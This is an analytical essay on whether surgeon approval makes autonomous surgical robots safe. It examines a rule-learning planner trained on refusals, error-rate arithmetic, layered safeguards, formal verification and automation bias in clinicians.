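*First Study in Men Evaluating a Surgical Robotic Tool* (Topsakal, Heuninck and colleagues, 2022) describes a later system that also drills the opening into the inner ear. The surgeon can't continuously see the tip of the drill and has to follow a graph of the force on it. The surgeon confirms when the drill touches the bone and when it breaks through. After stopping the drill, the surgeon can inspect the opening with an endoscope, resume the plan, drill a chosen distance further or finish by hand. These choices suit drilling better than a plain yes or no because the surgeon may agree with the direction but not the depth.

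Checks like these can take much longer than the robot's own work. In Caversaccio and colleagues' trial, drilling to the stopping point took 6 minutes on average, while the scan and its analysis took 54 minutes. Most of that time went to gathering information for the decision, so a faster way to answer yes or no wouldn't have saved much.

Levy, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical evaluation of a robotic system for precise CT-guided percutaneous procedures*, compared two hospitals that used the same needle robot for biopsies but stopped it at different intervals. At each checkpoint, the team took a scan and could correct the needle's path before the robot continued. One hospital averaged 4.6 checkpoints per biopsy and took 43.8 minutes from planning to target. The other averaged 1.8 checkpoints and took 30.5 minutes. The needle ended up an average of 1.9 mm from the target at the first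 hospital and 1.5 mm at the second, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

The extra stops therefore did not measurably improve accuracy. But the study covered only 32 biopsies, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways, so it can't rule out a modest benefit. Levy and colleagues conclude that choosing the number of checkpoints carefully can reduce time and radiation without making the needle less accurate.

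## Do refusals improve the robot's later plans?

The Verona group's learning program rewrites the planner's rules after each refusal. Meli and Fiorini report that this made the rules more accurate, but in their detailed results the new rules allowed more of the forbidden actions as well as more of the correct ones.

### From an answer to an example

The method is inductive logic programming (ILP). An ILP program starts with background knowledge, candidate rules and examples, and searches for a combination of rules that accounts for the examples. The Verona group uses ILASP (Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs), a system from Imperial College London. ILASP writes its rules in the planner's language, so the planner can use them directly.

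ILASP learns rules from positive examples, which the rules must make possible, and negative examples, which the rules must never produce. *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2020) illustrates this with three coins. Someone flips all three and sees heads, tails, heads. The shortest program that explains this lists the result. A second flip gives heads, heads, tails, which the list doesn't allow, so ILASP instead learns that every coin lands on either heads or tails. This rule also allows the first coin to land on tails, which nobody has seen. If the user knows this can't happen, they add a negative example, and ILASP adds the fact that the first coin lands on heads.

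Learning from so few examples is useful in surgery, where recordings are scarce. But the learner may allow something nobody has observed unless a negative example forbids it.

For the robot, each example also needs a context, because an action can be right in one scene and wrong in another. In the scene with the red and blue rings, arm 1 can't reach the blue ring. Meli and colleagues recorded this as a negative example in their 2021 study. Shortened and put into the notation used above, it looks like this:

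```
#neg(ex2, {move(psm1, ring, blue)}, {}, {
    reachable(psm1, ring, red),
    reachable(psm2, ring, blue),
    placed(ring, red, peg, grey), ... }).
```

The first braces hold the forbidden action and the last hold the context. The middle braces are empty here, but in a positive example they list the alternatives that did not happen, such as the same kind of movement by the other arm.

The 2025 program also compares the facts before and after each movement. If a fact appears or disappears, the program stores an example of the action's effect.

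### The shortest rules that fit

ILASP selects the shortest rules that fit the examples. It measures length in atoms, which are single statements such as `closed_gripper(A)`. Meli and Fiorini allowed up to six atoms per rule, which gave ILASP about 10,200 candidate rules for each action.

This preference for shorter rules has a drawback for safety. Each condition in a rule that permits an action limits when the action is allowed, so a shorter rule tends to permit more. Nothing leads the learner to include a condition unless one of the examples requires it.

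The group also used ILASP in an earlier, offline stage to learn rules from recordings. Software can misread a recording, so each example from this stage has a weight that reflects how confident the software was. ILASP may ignore an example, but it pays a penalty equal to the weight. It looks for the rules with the lowest cost:

cost = length of the rules + total weight of the examples they don't fit

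Meli and Fiorini illustrate this with two recorded releases in which arm 1 opens its gripper and arm 2 doesn't. In the first, which has a weight of 1, both grippers start closed but only arm 1 is at a peg. In the second, which has a weight of 2, both arms are at pegs but only arm 1's gripper starts closed.

| Candidate rule | Length | Weight of examples not fitted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An arm releases if it is at a peg | 2 | 2 | 4 |
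| An arm releases if its gripper is closed | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| An arm releases if it is at a peg and its gripper is closed | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The first rule fails on the second recording because it would make arm 2 release as well. The second rule fails on the first recording for the same reason. Meli and Fiorini calculate the scores of these two rules correctly but then choose the one with the higher (worse) score, evidently by mistake. They don't consider the third rule, which fits both recordings and ties for the lowest score. If the first recording had a weight of 2 instead of 1, the third rule alone would have the lowest score. ILASP therefore accepts a longer rule only when the examples it fits carry enough weight.

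### What the robot learned from three recordings

The offline stage used the three teleoperated recordings of peg transfer, and the program dropped examples with below-average confidence. It had no negative examples, because a recording shows what the person did, not what they would have refused. Its only evidence about what not to do came from the alternatives that didn't happen.

Meli and Fiorini tested the learned rules on 1,000 randomly generated scenes. In each scene, they compared the actions that the learned rules allowed with those that their hand-written rules allowed. They used three standard measures:

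- Precision: of the actions that the learned rules allow, the share that the hand-written rules also allow.
- Recall: of the actions that the hand-written rules allow, the share that the learned rules also allow.
- F1: a combined score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision matters most for safety, because when it is low, the learned rules allow forbidden actions, which the planner could then propose. Low recall makes the planner miss actions it could have used, which is more likely to cause delay than harm.

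Learned rules that forbid too much can have the same F1 as learned rules that allow too much. Suppose the hand-written rules allow four moves. If the learned rules allow two of them and nothing else, precision is 1.00, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.67. If they allow all four plus four forbidden moves, precision is 0.50, recall is 1.00 and F1 is still 0.67.

The learned rules had an average F1 of 0.88 across six kinds of action and the effects on five kinds of fact. The score fell to 0.64 when software identified the actions from movement data alone, and to 0.73 when the researchers left out the alternatives that didn't happen. The second drop suggests that refusals could be valuable, since even weak evidence about what not to do improved the rules.

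These scores measure agreement with the hand-written rules, which aren't perfect. For example, those rules allow an arm to grasp a ring when its gripper is already closed. The learned rule requires an open gripper, which is more sensible but lowers its recall.

### Forty-two actions and thirteen refusals

The second experiment started from these learned rules and added a person's feedback. The robot worked through three simulated scenes of increasing difficulty. In the first, it did not have to pass any rings from one arm to the other. In the second it did, and in the third, rings occupied some of the pegs it needed.

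The three scenes took 42 actions in total. The person refused 13 proposals, about 30%. Meli and Fiorini don't separate unsafe actions from useless ones, so some of those refused may have been only useless.

The median learning time was 2.81 seconds, with an interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values) of 6.07 seconds, so at least a quarter of the runs took six seconds or more. A delay of this length seems acceptable for peg transfer, though a surgeon might find it irritating if it came after every third action.

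Meli and Fiorini tested the final rules on random scenes again and report that the mean F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.93. They don't say how many refusals occurred in each scene, so we can't tell whether refusals became less frequent. A more direct test would repeat scenes of similar difficulty, with and without learning, and count the refusals.

The paper's results for the individual rules don't support this figure. The mean of the 11 median F1 scores is 0.88 before refinement, as reported, but the same calculation gives 0.87 afterwards. By these numbers, the refusals produced no overall improvement.

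Most of the discrepancy comes from the F1 for the fact "an arm is at a ring", which is printed as 0.29, down from 1.00. The table marks this result as unchanged, while the text says it got worse. The digits may have been swapped, since a value of 0.92 would make the mean 0.93. This is only a guess, and 0.92 would still conflict with the "unchanged" mark.

The F1 median changed for only three of the 11 rules. The table below shows these three and the rule for moving to a ring, whose F1 stayed the same although its precision and recall changed sharply:

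| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to a ring | 1.00 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 1.00 | 0.67 → 0.67 |
| Moving to a peg | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.93 |
| Effect: an arm is at the centre | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.67 → 0.83 | 0.75 → 0.90 |
| Effect: an arm is at a ring | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.63 | 1.00 → 0.29 |

Each number is a separate median over the test scenes, so the F1 in a row may differ from the F1 calculated from that row's precision and recall.

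Even if 0.93 is correct, nearly all of the gain comes from the rule for moving to a peg. The rule for moving to a ring became less safe. Before refinement, it allowed too few moves, but they were nearly always correct. Afterwards, it allowed all the correct moves and, in a typical scene, about as many forbidden ones.

Precision also became worryingly variable after refinement. Its interquartile range rose from 0.00 to 1.00 for all three kinds of move (to a ring, to a peg and to the centre). Precision can only lie between 0 and 1, so after refinement it must have been zero in roughly a quarter of the scenes or more. The random scenes may include arrangements that would rarely occur in practice, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of the robot's real proposals would be wrong.

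The two rounds of testing may not be fully comparable either. The grasping rule is the same before and after refinement, apart from an apparent misprint, yet the interquartile range of its F1 score grew from 0.00 to 1.00. An unchanged rule should produce similar scores, so the test scenes or the scoring probably differed.

### What the final rules allow

Meli and Fiorini print the rules themselves, which show more clearly what the robot gained and lost.

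Some changes to the rules are improvements. The offline rules let an arm move to a ring only if it could also reach the peg of the same colour, so an arm couldn't fetch a ring to hand it over. They also let an arm carry a ring only to the peg of the same colour, so the planner couldn't put a ring on a grey peg to make room. The refined rules remove both restrictions. The robot probably learned this from the actions the person named, since a refusal alone can't show that a rule is too strict.

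But the refined rules contain none of the four constraints in the hand-written program. They allow an arm to:

- move to a ring with its gripper closed;
- move to a peg that already has a ring on it;
- carry a ring to a peg without first extracting it from its current peg;
- carry a ring to the centre without first extracting it.

The offline rules had included the first of these safeguards, but the robot lost it during refinement, probably because of the preference for short rules. If the person never refused a move with a closed gripper, no negative example made the safeguard necessary, and leaving it out shortened the rule.

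This could lead to bad plans, because the solver also looks for the shortest plan. In the plan worked out earlier, moving the red ring from its grey peg took five actions, including the extraction. Under the refined rules as printed, the planner could skip the extraction and reach the goal in four, the same mistake the person corrected with the yellow ring in the 2022 test.

The change to the effect rule is harder to judge. Under the refined rules, an arm stops being at a ring only when it releases the ring at a peg or when the other arm takes the ring away from the centre. If an arm leaves one ring for another, the planner's model still places it at the first. Meli and Fiorini acknowledge this gap and say more runs would be needed to fill it. The hand-written rule is also wrong as printed. Under that rule, an arm stops being at a ring whenever it moves to a peg, even if it is carrying the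 ring there, so the planner could never release the ring. A low score against the hand-written rule may therefore partly reflect the error in that rule.

Errors in the effect rules matter more in the later steps of a long plan, because those steps depend on the planner's own predictions. If the robot requests approval before every action, the sensors supply new facts after each movement, so the errors matter less.

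### Refusals correct only the mistakes that occur

The 2021 study suggests that the learner can do better with better examples. Meli and colleagues labelled the actions in their videos by hand and also marked actions that would have been wrong, as an expert might when reviewing a recording. This gave them 41 positive examples and 33 negative ones, 20 of them forbidden moves to a ring. ILASP recovered equivalents of all five constraints in the hand-written program they used at the time, including the ban on moving to a ring with a closed gripper. The learned rules also shortened some of the long planning times that the hand-written rules had caused.

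The two studies differ in other ways, notably in how clean their data were. Still, refusals are plausibly less informative than examples chosen by an expert, because a supervisor can refuse only what the planner proposes, while an expert can think of dangerous actions in advance and mark each one as forbidden.

A faulty rule can therefore survive refinement if no situation arises that exposes the fault. The rule that lets one arm extract a ring that only the other arm has reached remained after refinement. Its median F1 was 1.00 both before and after, so the test scenes rarely exposed the fault.

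One remedy would be for the surgeons and programmers to list dangerous actions before the operation, as negative examples, and require every new set of rules to forbid them. They could also prevent the learner from changing the most important constraints, so that a refusal could add restrictions but never remove these. The Verona group tested neither idea in the refinement stage.

### When the person or the camera is wrong

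Meli and Fiorini treat every answer from the person as certain, so the online learner's new rules must fit all of them. The offline learner can ignore a doubtful example.

Mistakes can therefore disrupt the learning. If the person approves an action and later refuses it in a scene with the same facts, no set of rules can fit both answers, so the learner has no solution. If the facts differ slightly, it may find rules that fit both answers by relying on an irrelevant difference, such as the position of another ring.

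The program can also store a correct refusal as a wrong example. If the camera misses a ring on a peg and the person refuses a move there, the program stores the refusal but records the peg as empty. The learner then has to forbid a move that would normally be correct.

Giving the person's answers finite weights would make the learner more tolerant of mistaken ones. Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, deliberately mislabelled 20% of the examples in two artificial tasks concerning properties of graphs and preferences between journeys. ILASP still achieved well over 90% accuracy. This shows that the software can cope with errors, but not that a surgical robot would learn safely from answers that contain them.

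Tolerating noise also carries a risk. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) used ILASP to learn the stages of a task from unreliable sensor data. They warn that rare but valid examples can look like noise and receive low weights, so the learner may ignore them. In surgery, the ignored example might be a single refusal that concerned a rare and dangerous situation.

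Parac and colleagues reduce this problem by generating extra examples from the rules the system has already learned, so that it keeps those rules when new data no longer illustrate them. A similar step might have kept the open-gripper condition in the Verona rules, though it could equally preserve old mistakes.

Meli and Fiorini did not test any of these problems with mistaken feedback. Their refinement experiment also did not involve a physical robot, real tissue or a group of independent surgeons.

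### Other ways to learn from corrections

Researchers outside the Verona project are also interested in robots that learn from surgeons' feedback. In *Teach Me How to Learn*, Gomaa, Feld and colleagues (2023) proposed an apprenticeship in which a surgeon first demonstrates actions and then judges the robot's attempts. They found little work that combined neural networks and symbolic rules for surgical robots in this way, and their own proposal was an untested concept.

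Trials with real human corrections have also been uncommon. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that earlier work on robots that request human intervention mainly used simulated tasks and simulated supervisors. The study used a physical da Vinci Research Kit and real interventions, but it examined when the robot should hand over control, not whether the robot planned better afterwards.

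Outside surgery, some robots learn from corrections to their movement. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) describes a system that learns when a robot is likely to need correction and which way people tend to adjust it. In a marker-insertion task, it recognised 17 of the 36 moments when a person had stepped in, using data held back from training. The corrections were fairly consistent, with two or three directions of movement accounting for at least 96% of the size of the corrections across a seven-jointed arm. A refusal in the Verona system contains no such information about movement, because it concerns a named action and not the path of the arm.

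A robot can also learn from demonstrations of an operation instead of from refusals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), a robot trained this way completed the removal of the appendix in three of four live rabbits. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped the arm before the learned program could act. This is much closer to real surgery than moving simulated rings, but the robot did not learn from a surgeon's objections to its plans.

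## Does human approval make the operation safe?

The argument for approval is that the robot can't move without a person's consent, so an unsafe proposal does no harm if the person refuses it. Each refusal also corrects the planner's rules, so unsafe proposals should become rarer. Meli and Fiorini conclude that execution of the whole task is "guaranteed to be safe, neglecting human fallacies".

This conclusion depends on five assumptions:

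- The person recognises every unsafe action and refuses it.
- Any action the person names instead is safe.
- The robot does what the person approved.
- The scene doesn't change between the proposal and the movement.
- Waiting for an answer does no harm.

The phrase "human fallacies" covers mistakes in judging proposals and naming alternatives. The other three assumptions can fail even if the person makes no mistakes. Learning hasn't solved this problem so far, since the refined rules in the Verona experiment allowed more forbidden moves to a ring than the original rules did.

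### Judging and naming actions

Errors in bone surgery can be much harder to see than a ring still on its peg on a pegboard. The robot's movements depend on registration, the step that aligns a scan with the patient on the table. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, report that people who checked such alignments did better than chance, but not well enough for reliable verification.

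In the Verona loop, nothing checks the action that the person names after a refusal. The planner's rules would be a poor check, because the person often has to name an action when those rules are wrong. With the yellow ring, the planner had no rule for extraction, so a check against its rules would have blocked the correct command.

A limit on where the instrument may go avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the plan. In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed a limit that keeps the needle tip inside a region around the wound so the robot can't pull the needle out and tear the tissue. The limit can also stay on while the surgeon controls the robot by hand. They tested it only on a recorded movement from a simulator.

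### From approval to movement

When a person approves a named action, the control software still chooses the instrument's path. The instrument may also not be exactly where the software calculates it to be. Empleo and colleagues point out that the da Vinci arms measure joint positions only at the motors, so slack in the cables that drive the instrument makes the calculated position inaccurate.

Software faults can also cause errors. In *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems*, Alemzadeh and colleagues (2015) analysed the hazards of the Raven II research robot by inserting faults into its software. Approval does not protect against a fault that changes the robot's movement after the surgeon has approved it.

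The scene may also change while the surgeon decides. In Meli and Fiorini's procedure, the robot does not read the sensors again between the surgeon's answer and the movement. This matters little on a pegboard, but a patient's breathing alone can move the target. Yip and Das explain that CyberKnife tracks the tumour by taking periodic X-ray images and relating its position to markers on a tight vest. It updates the target in real time, so the robot continues to follow the target after the surgeon approves it.

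In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed the hazards of MammoBot, a two-armed research robot that supports patients with limited upper-body strength during breast X-rays. They asked what would happen if the robot's action at each point in the procedure were missing, unprompted, early, late or wrong, and how the users' own actions could become unsafe. Many of the hazards came from mismatched timing, premature actions and misread system states rather than from broken parts.

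MammoBot's design therefore allows the robot to move only if the radiographer has approved the movement and the system has verified the patient's posture and confirmed that it is ready. MammoBot doesn't perform surgery, but an approval step in surgery could use the same arrangement to block an approval that comes too early.

### When waiting does harm

Meli and Fiorini consider their learning times compatible with tasks that have "non-strict real-time requirements", but controlling bleeding has strict time limits. A cut vessel keeps bleeding while the program learns and the surgeon reads the next request, and the blood soon hides the structures the surgeon must see to judge that request.

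If each answer took five seconds, the twelve approvals for the red and blue rings would add a minute. That delay is a nuisance in a training exercise but could be dangerous when an artery is open. In an emergency, the surgeon needs immediate, direct control of the instruments.

A paused robot may also be holding tissue under tension or a needle halfway through a wound, and letting go could be worse than staying still. When a MammoBot session ends, the arms become compliant but keep supporting the patient for a few seconds until staff take over.

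Pulling back isn't always safe either. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) describes a robot that steers a guidewire through blood vessels and can withdraw it automatically when a program predicts failure. The paper notes that it hasn't shown this withdrawal to be safe or beneficial. Designers therefore have to decide, for each stage of a procedure, what the robot can safely do if the human doesn't respond.

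### How small error rates add up

Even an attentive person will miss some bad proposals. The person in the Verona refinement experiment refused 13 proposals over 42 actions. Suppose a run contains *n* bad proposals and the person catches each one with probability *c*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is:

P = 1 − cⁿ

If the robot makes 13 bad proposals and the person has a 95% chance of catching each, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. With a 99% chance of catching each, it is about 12%. To bring the chance of missing any below 1%, the person would have to miss fewer than one bad proposal in about 1,300.

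The result depends heavily on the number of bad proposals:

| Chance of catching each one | 6 bad proposals | 13 bad proposals | 130 bad proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 26% | 49% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 6% | 12% | 73% |

The column for six is for the case where only about half of the refused actions were unsafe and the rest were merely useless. The column for 130 is for a task ten times as long in which the planner doesn't improve.

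The true number of bad proposals could also be higher than 13, because the experiment counted only those the person refused and would have missed any the person wrongly approved.

The assumption that a surgeon's misses are independent is probably false, because a tired surgeon might miss several bad proposals in a row. For the same average miss rate, this clustering makes runs with at least one error less likely but runs with several errors more likely.

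The risk is higher if the person sometimes names a wrong alternative after refusing a proposal. If they catch 95% of bad proposals and name a wrong action after 1% of refusals, the chance of at least one error over the 13 bad proposals rises from 49% to about 55%.

These are the chances that the robot performs a wrong action, and many wrong actions do no harm. For example, moving an empty gripper to a peg only wastes a few seconds. Still, the calculation shows why a guarantee can't depend on a person who is very good, but not perfect, at spotting errors.

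### Protection that doesn't rely on attention

Some safeguards work without a person watching. The simplest for a symbolic planner is a short list of constraints that the learning program can't change. Meli and Fiorini suggest a related technique, shielding, in which a separate program blocks forbidden actions. They propose it, along with formal verification, for a future version that reasons with probabilities.

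Unlike constraints on named actions, forbidden zones control the path of the instrument. The MAKO bone-cutting robot already uses a virtual boundary of this kind, but *Safety-Ensured Robotic Control Framework for Cutting Task Automation in Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* (2025) warns that such boundaries generally lack formal safety guarantees. The paper instead proposes a control barrier function, a mathematical rule that limits the robot's movement near a boundary.

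Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, applied this method to the da Vinci Research Kit. Let *b* be a number that is positive outside the forbidden zone and zero at its edge. At each moment, a filter chooses the movement closest to the one the robot's program requested, on the condition that:

db/dt ≥ −γ·b

In the simplest case, *b* is the distance to the zone, and the instrument may approach no faster than γ times that distance. If γ is 5 per second, the limit is 50 mm per second at 10 mm, 5 mm per second at 1 mm, and zero at the edge. The full version adds a margin for errors in the software's model of how the robot moves.

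In ten trials on the physical robot, a learned program entered the zone every time without the filter and never with it. In simulation with the filter, one learned program stayed out of the zone in all eight combinations of task and zone shape, but another entered it in up to 18% of runs, even though the mathematical proof rules this out. Presumably one of the proof's assumptions, such as the limit on model error, didn't hold in those runs.

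A program can stay out of the zone and still fail to finish the task. With one shape of zone, the less reliable program picked up the needle without a violation in only 12% of runs. The researchers placed the zones by hand and kept them still. In a patient, someone or something would have to locate each vessel and keep its zone up to date.

Force limits restrict how hard the robot can push or pull on tissue it is supposed to touch. They require a good measurement of force, but the tissue-retraction robot had only an estimate. MammoBot measures force directly with a sensor at each wrist, but such a sensor is much easier to fit on a large arm than on a thin surgical instrument.

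A runtime monitor checks for signs of a problem during a movement. Yasar, Evans and Alemzadeh argued in *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (2019) that the monitor's limits on movement should depend on the current step, since a movement that is normal in one step may be dangerous in another. They analysed recordings of training tasks and found that each step had consistent limits across different operators. When a movement violated these limits, there was often enough time to correct it before the resulting unsafe event.

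Monitors can also raise too many alarms. In simulation, the failure predictors for the guidewire robot detected at least 99.3% of failures, typically 20 to 27 control steps in advance. But on physical models of blood vessels, the predicted risk also frequently passed the warning threshold during successful runs. An operator who sees many such warnings may start to ignore them or may withdraw the wire unnecessarily.

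A stop control is a useful last resort, but it depends on somebody noticing the problem. MammoBot lets the patient and the radiographer stop the arms, by voice or through the operator interface. A separate hardware stop disables the motors directly, so it should still work if the software fails.

### What a proof can cover

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a design meets a stated requirement for every possible input. Testing can only sample those inputs.

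Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013), in *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, examined a robot for surgery at the base of the skull. The surgeon and the robot hold the same tool, and the surgeon marks out the safe region with flat boundaries. As the tool nears a boundary, the control program reduces its movement towards it:

v₁ = v − (1 − d/D)(v·n)n

Here v is the tool's velocity, d its distance from the boundary, D the distance at which slowing begins, and n the direction straight away from the boundary. At the boundary, d is zero and the program removes all movement towards it. With several boundaries, the program applies the formula to each in turn.

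This fails where two boundaries meet at a sharp angle. Suppose they meet at 60 degrees and the tool slides along the first boundary into the corner at 10 mm per second. The program removes the movement towards the second boundary, but the remaining movement carries the tool through the first boundary at about 4.3 mm per second. The designers had noticed something irregular about sharp angles but weren't sure whether it mattered in practice.

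Kouskoulas and colleagues proved that the algorithm was unsafe in general, then designed a new one and produced a computer-checked proof that it is safe. The proof covers any number of boundaries and allows for the delay in the computer's response. KIT's *Provable Safety in Medical Robotics* reports two errors in the robot that were found and fixed through this kind of analysis.

The proof shows that a tool that starts in the safe region stays there. It can't show that the surgeon put the boundaries in the right place or that the scan lines up with the skull. It also covers only the algorithm's design, so engineers have to verify separately that the code follows it.

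A proof like this complements approval well because it covers every possible hand movement, more than a surgeon could test against the boundary. The surgeon can judge whether the boundary suits the patient, which the proof doesn't cover.

A safety case combines such pieces into a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The University of York's *SACE* (2022, updated July 2026) describes how to build one for an autonomous system. A convincing safety case for an approval gate would need evidence for each of the five assumptions, but Meli and Fiorini's experiments mostly test the planner's rules.

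### When two layers fail together

A second layer can reduce the risk sharply. Let *m* be the chance that the person misses a bad proposal, and *k* the chance that the second layer misses it too, given that the person already has. The chance that at least one of *n* bad proposals gets through both is:

P = 1 − (1 − m·k)ⁿ

Suppose the person misses 5% of bad proposals and an independent safeguard misses 10%. Then *m·k* is 0.005, and the chance that at least one of 13 bad proposals gets past both falls from 49% to about 6%. Adding the safeguard reduces the chance more than raising the person's catch rate from 95% to 99% would, and may well be easier.

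The safeguard adds less protection if it tends to miss the same bad proposals as the person. It might still miss 10% of all bad proposals but half of those the person misses. Then *k* is 0.5 and the chance is about 28%. If the safeguard misses everything the person misses, it adds no protection.

A likely cause of such failures is that the person and the planner rely on the same information. When the camera misses a ring, the planner treats its peg as empty, and so would a person who relies on the same software's display of the scene. Forbidden zones have the same weakness, because a bad registration shifts the zone along with the plan. Cho and colleagues warn that sensing errors corrupt every later stage, however precise the robot is.

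Two safeguards are more useful if they use different sources of information. The surgeon could look at the tissue directly instead of at a reconstruction, or the robot could combine a camera with a force sensor. In the ear-drilling trial, the team took a new scan before the drill passed the facial nerve, so they didn't have to rely on the original alignment. *RoboAssist* uses an independent supervisor to monitor the robot's joints and movements, while a separate program checks images for people who come too close.

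Extra layers can also raise *m*, because a surgeon who knows that a filter will catch mistakes may check proposals less carefully. The formula still works, but only if *m* is measured in people who know about the filter.

### Safer than what?

Defenders of approval can reply that no form of surgery is free of error, so an approval step only has to be safer than the alternatives. Yip and Das point out that surgeons working alone get tired, their hands shake and their attention wanders. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025) cites two problems with full autonomy: operations are unpredictable, and a robot may not understand the situation well enough.

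The case for human approval is strong when the alternative is the same robot without supervision. An unsupervised robot would carry out all 13 bad proposals, while a person who catches 95% of them would let through 0.65 on average. Even a mediocre supervisor would prevent most of the errors, which makes the operation safer as long as the delays don't cause more harm than the refusals prevent.

A robot with human approval compares less favourably with a surgeon who operates directly. An average of 0.65 wrong actions in 42 is an error rate of about 1.5%. If a surgeon doing the same task by teleoperation made fewer errors, the robot with human approval would be less safe, unless the surgeon's errors were more serious. An experienced surgeon probably wouldn't try to carry away a ring that is still on a peg as often as once in every 65 actions. The robot may do better on tasks that depend on steadiness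 or precision, such as drilling a narrow tunnel through bone.

Meli and Fiorini didn't compare their system with either alternative. The defenders also give up the original claim with this reply, because a system can be safer than the alternatives and still be far from guaranteed safe. Whether the system is safer depends on the procedure, how often the planner is wrong, and how many of its errors the surgeon catches.

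## Will the surgeon notice a bad proposal?

There is no good estimate yet of how many bad proposals a surgeon would catch at an approval gate. The Verona experiments can't provide one, because the person at the keyboard was the only judge of which proposals were bad. Studies of other robotic assistants rarely measure this. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* reviewed the full text of 96 papers on robots that steer the camera or handle tissue for a surgeon, and excluded 41 because they reported nothing about human factors. The 32 papers it included mostly measured time, workload and comfort.

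The evidence therefore has to come from studies of people checking other kinds of machine output. Some are about surgery, but the larger ones are about radiology and colonoscopy.

### Checks close to the operating room

Before a robot drills into bone, someone has to decide whether the scan lines up with the patient. In *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, Cho, Do and colleagues (2025) asked five people with engineering backgrounds to make this decision. The participants saw X-ray images of cadaver pelvises, each with a computed alignment to a CT scan, and accepted or rejected the alignment. An alignment counted as good if its average error was below 2 mm. Each person judged 12 cases alone, 12 with an AI program's verdict, and 12 with the verdict and an explanation.

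| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 54.7% |
| People with the AI's verdict | 71% |
| People with the verdict and an explanation | 68.1% |
| The AI alone | 76% |

Cho and colleagues weighted the human scores to match the full test set, in which about 72% of the alignments were bad. Someone who rejected every alignment without looking would therefore have scored about 72%, higher than the participants did in any condition. Rejecting every alignment would be useless in surgery because no drilling could go ahead, but the comparison shows how weak the participants' checking was.

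The participants mostly did well when the AI was right but struggled to overrule it when it was wrong. The AI accepted about a quarter of the bad alignments, and these were the more dangerous errors. The task is realistic, but five engineers at a screen differ greatly from a surgical team operating on a patient.

A second study, *AI-Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, used recordings of real operations in which a surgeon had injured the ureter or the pancreas. Participants watched the videos with or without AI markings on the image and recorded an adverse event when they thought an injury had happened. In one video, 84.6% of the surgeons with a certificate in endoscopic surgery recognised the injury without the markings, and 70.4% did so with them. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the markings may not have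 done any harm. But even without them, about one in seven of these surgeons missed the injury while watching for one.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes an experiment by Leon and colleagues in which heart surgeons rated five language models' written answers to 15 complex cases. After seeing experts' reference answers, the surgeons changed 7.57% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way. When they misjudged an answer, they had usually rated it too favourably, and Leon and colleagues concluded that the main problem was surgeons accepting plausible but wrong reasoning. The surgeons had time to read and were not operating, which probably made the task easier than judging a robot's next move.

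### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A person with this bias may examine the case carefully and still follow the suggestion.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the clearest experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

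| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones fell far short of the 95% catch rate in the earlier calculation. Sánchez cautions that the readings had no consequences for patients and that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of clinical AI products. However, the person in the Verona refinement experiment refused almost exactly that share of proposals.

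A mammogram is also much harder to read than a pegboard. Surgery includes both easy and hard judgments. A needle outside the tissue is obvious, but an artery under a layer of fat may be as ambiguous as a shadow on a mammogram, and the robot's suggestion is likely to influence the surgeon more in such cases.

The bias also affects how people treat human advice. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when it came from a human expert as when it came from an AI system. A confident colleague might mislead a surgeon just as easily.

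People may still do better with suggestions than without them. In a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Sánchez points out that the evidence of benefit comes from large trials, while the evidence of harm comes from small studies, often with an artificially high share of errors.

### Complacency

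Complacency means checking less carefully because the machine is usually right, and a complacent person may hardly examine the case at all. With automation bias, a wrong suggestion sways the person's judgment toward the error.

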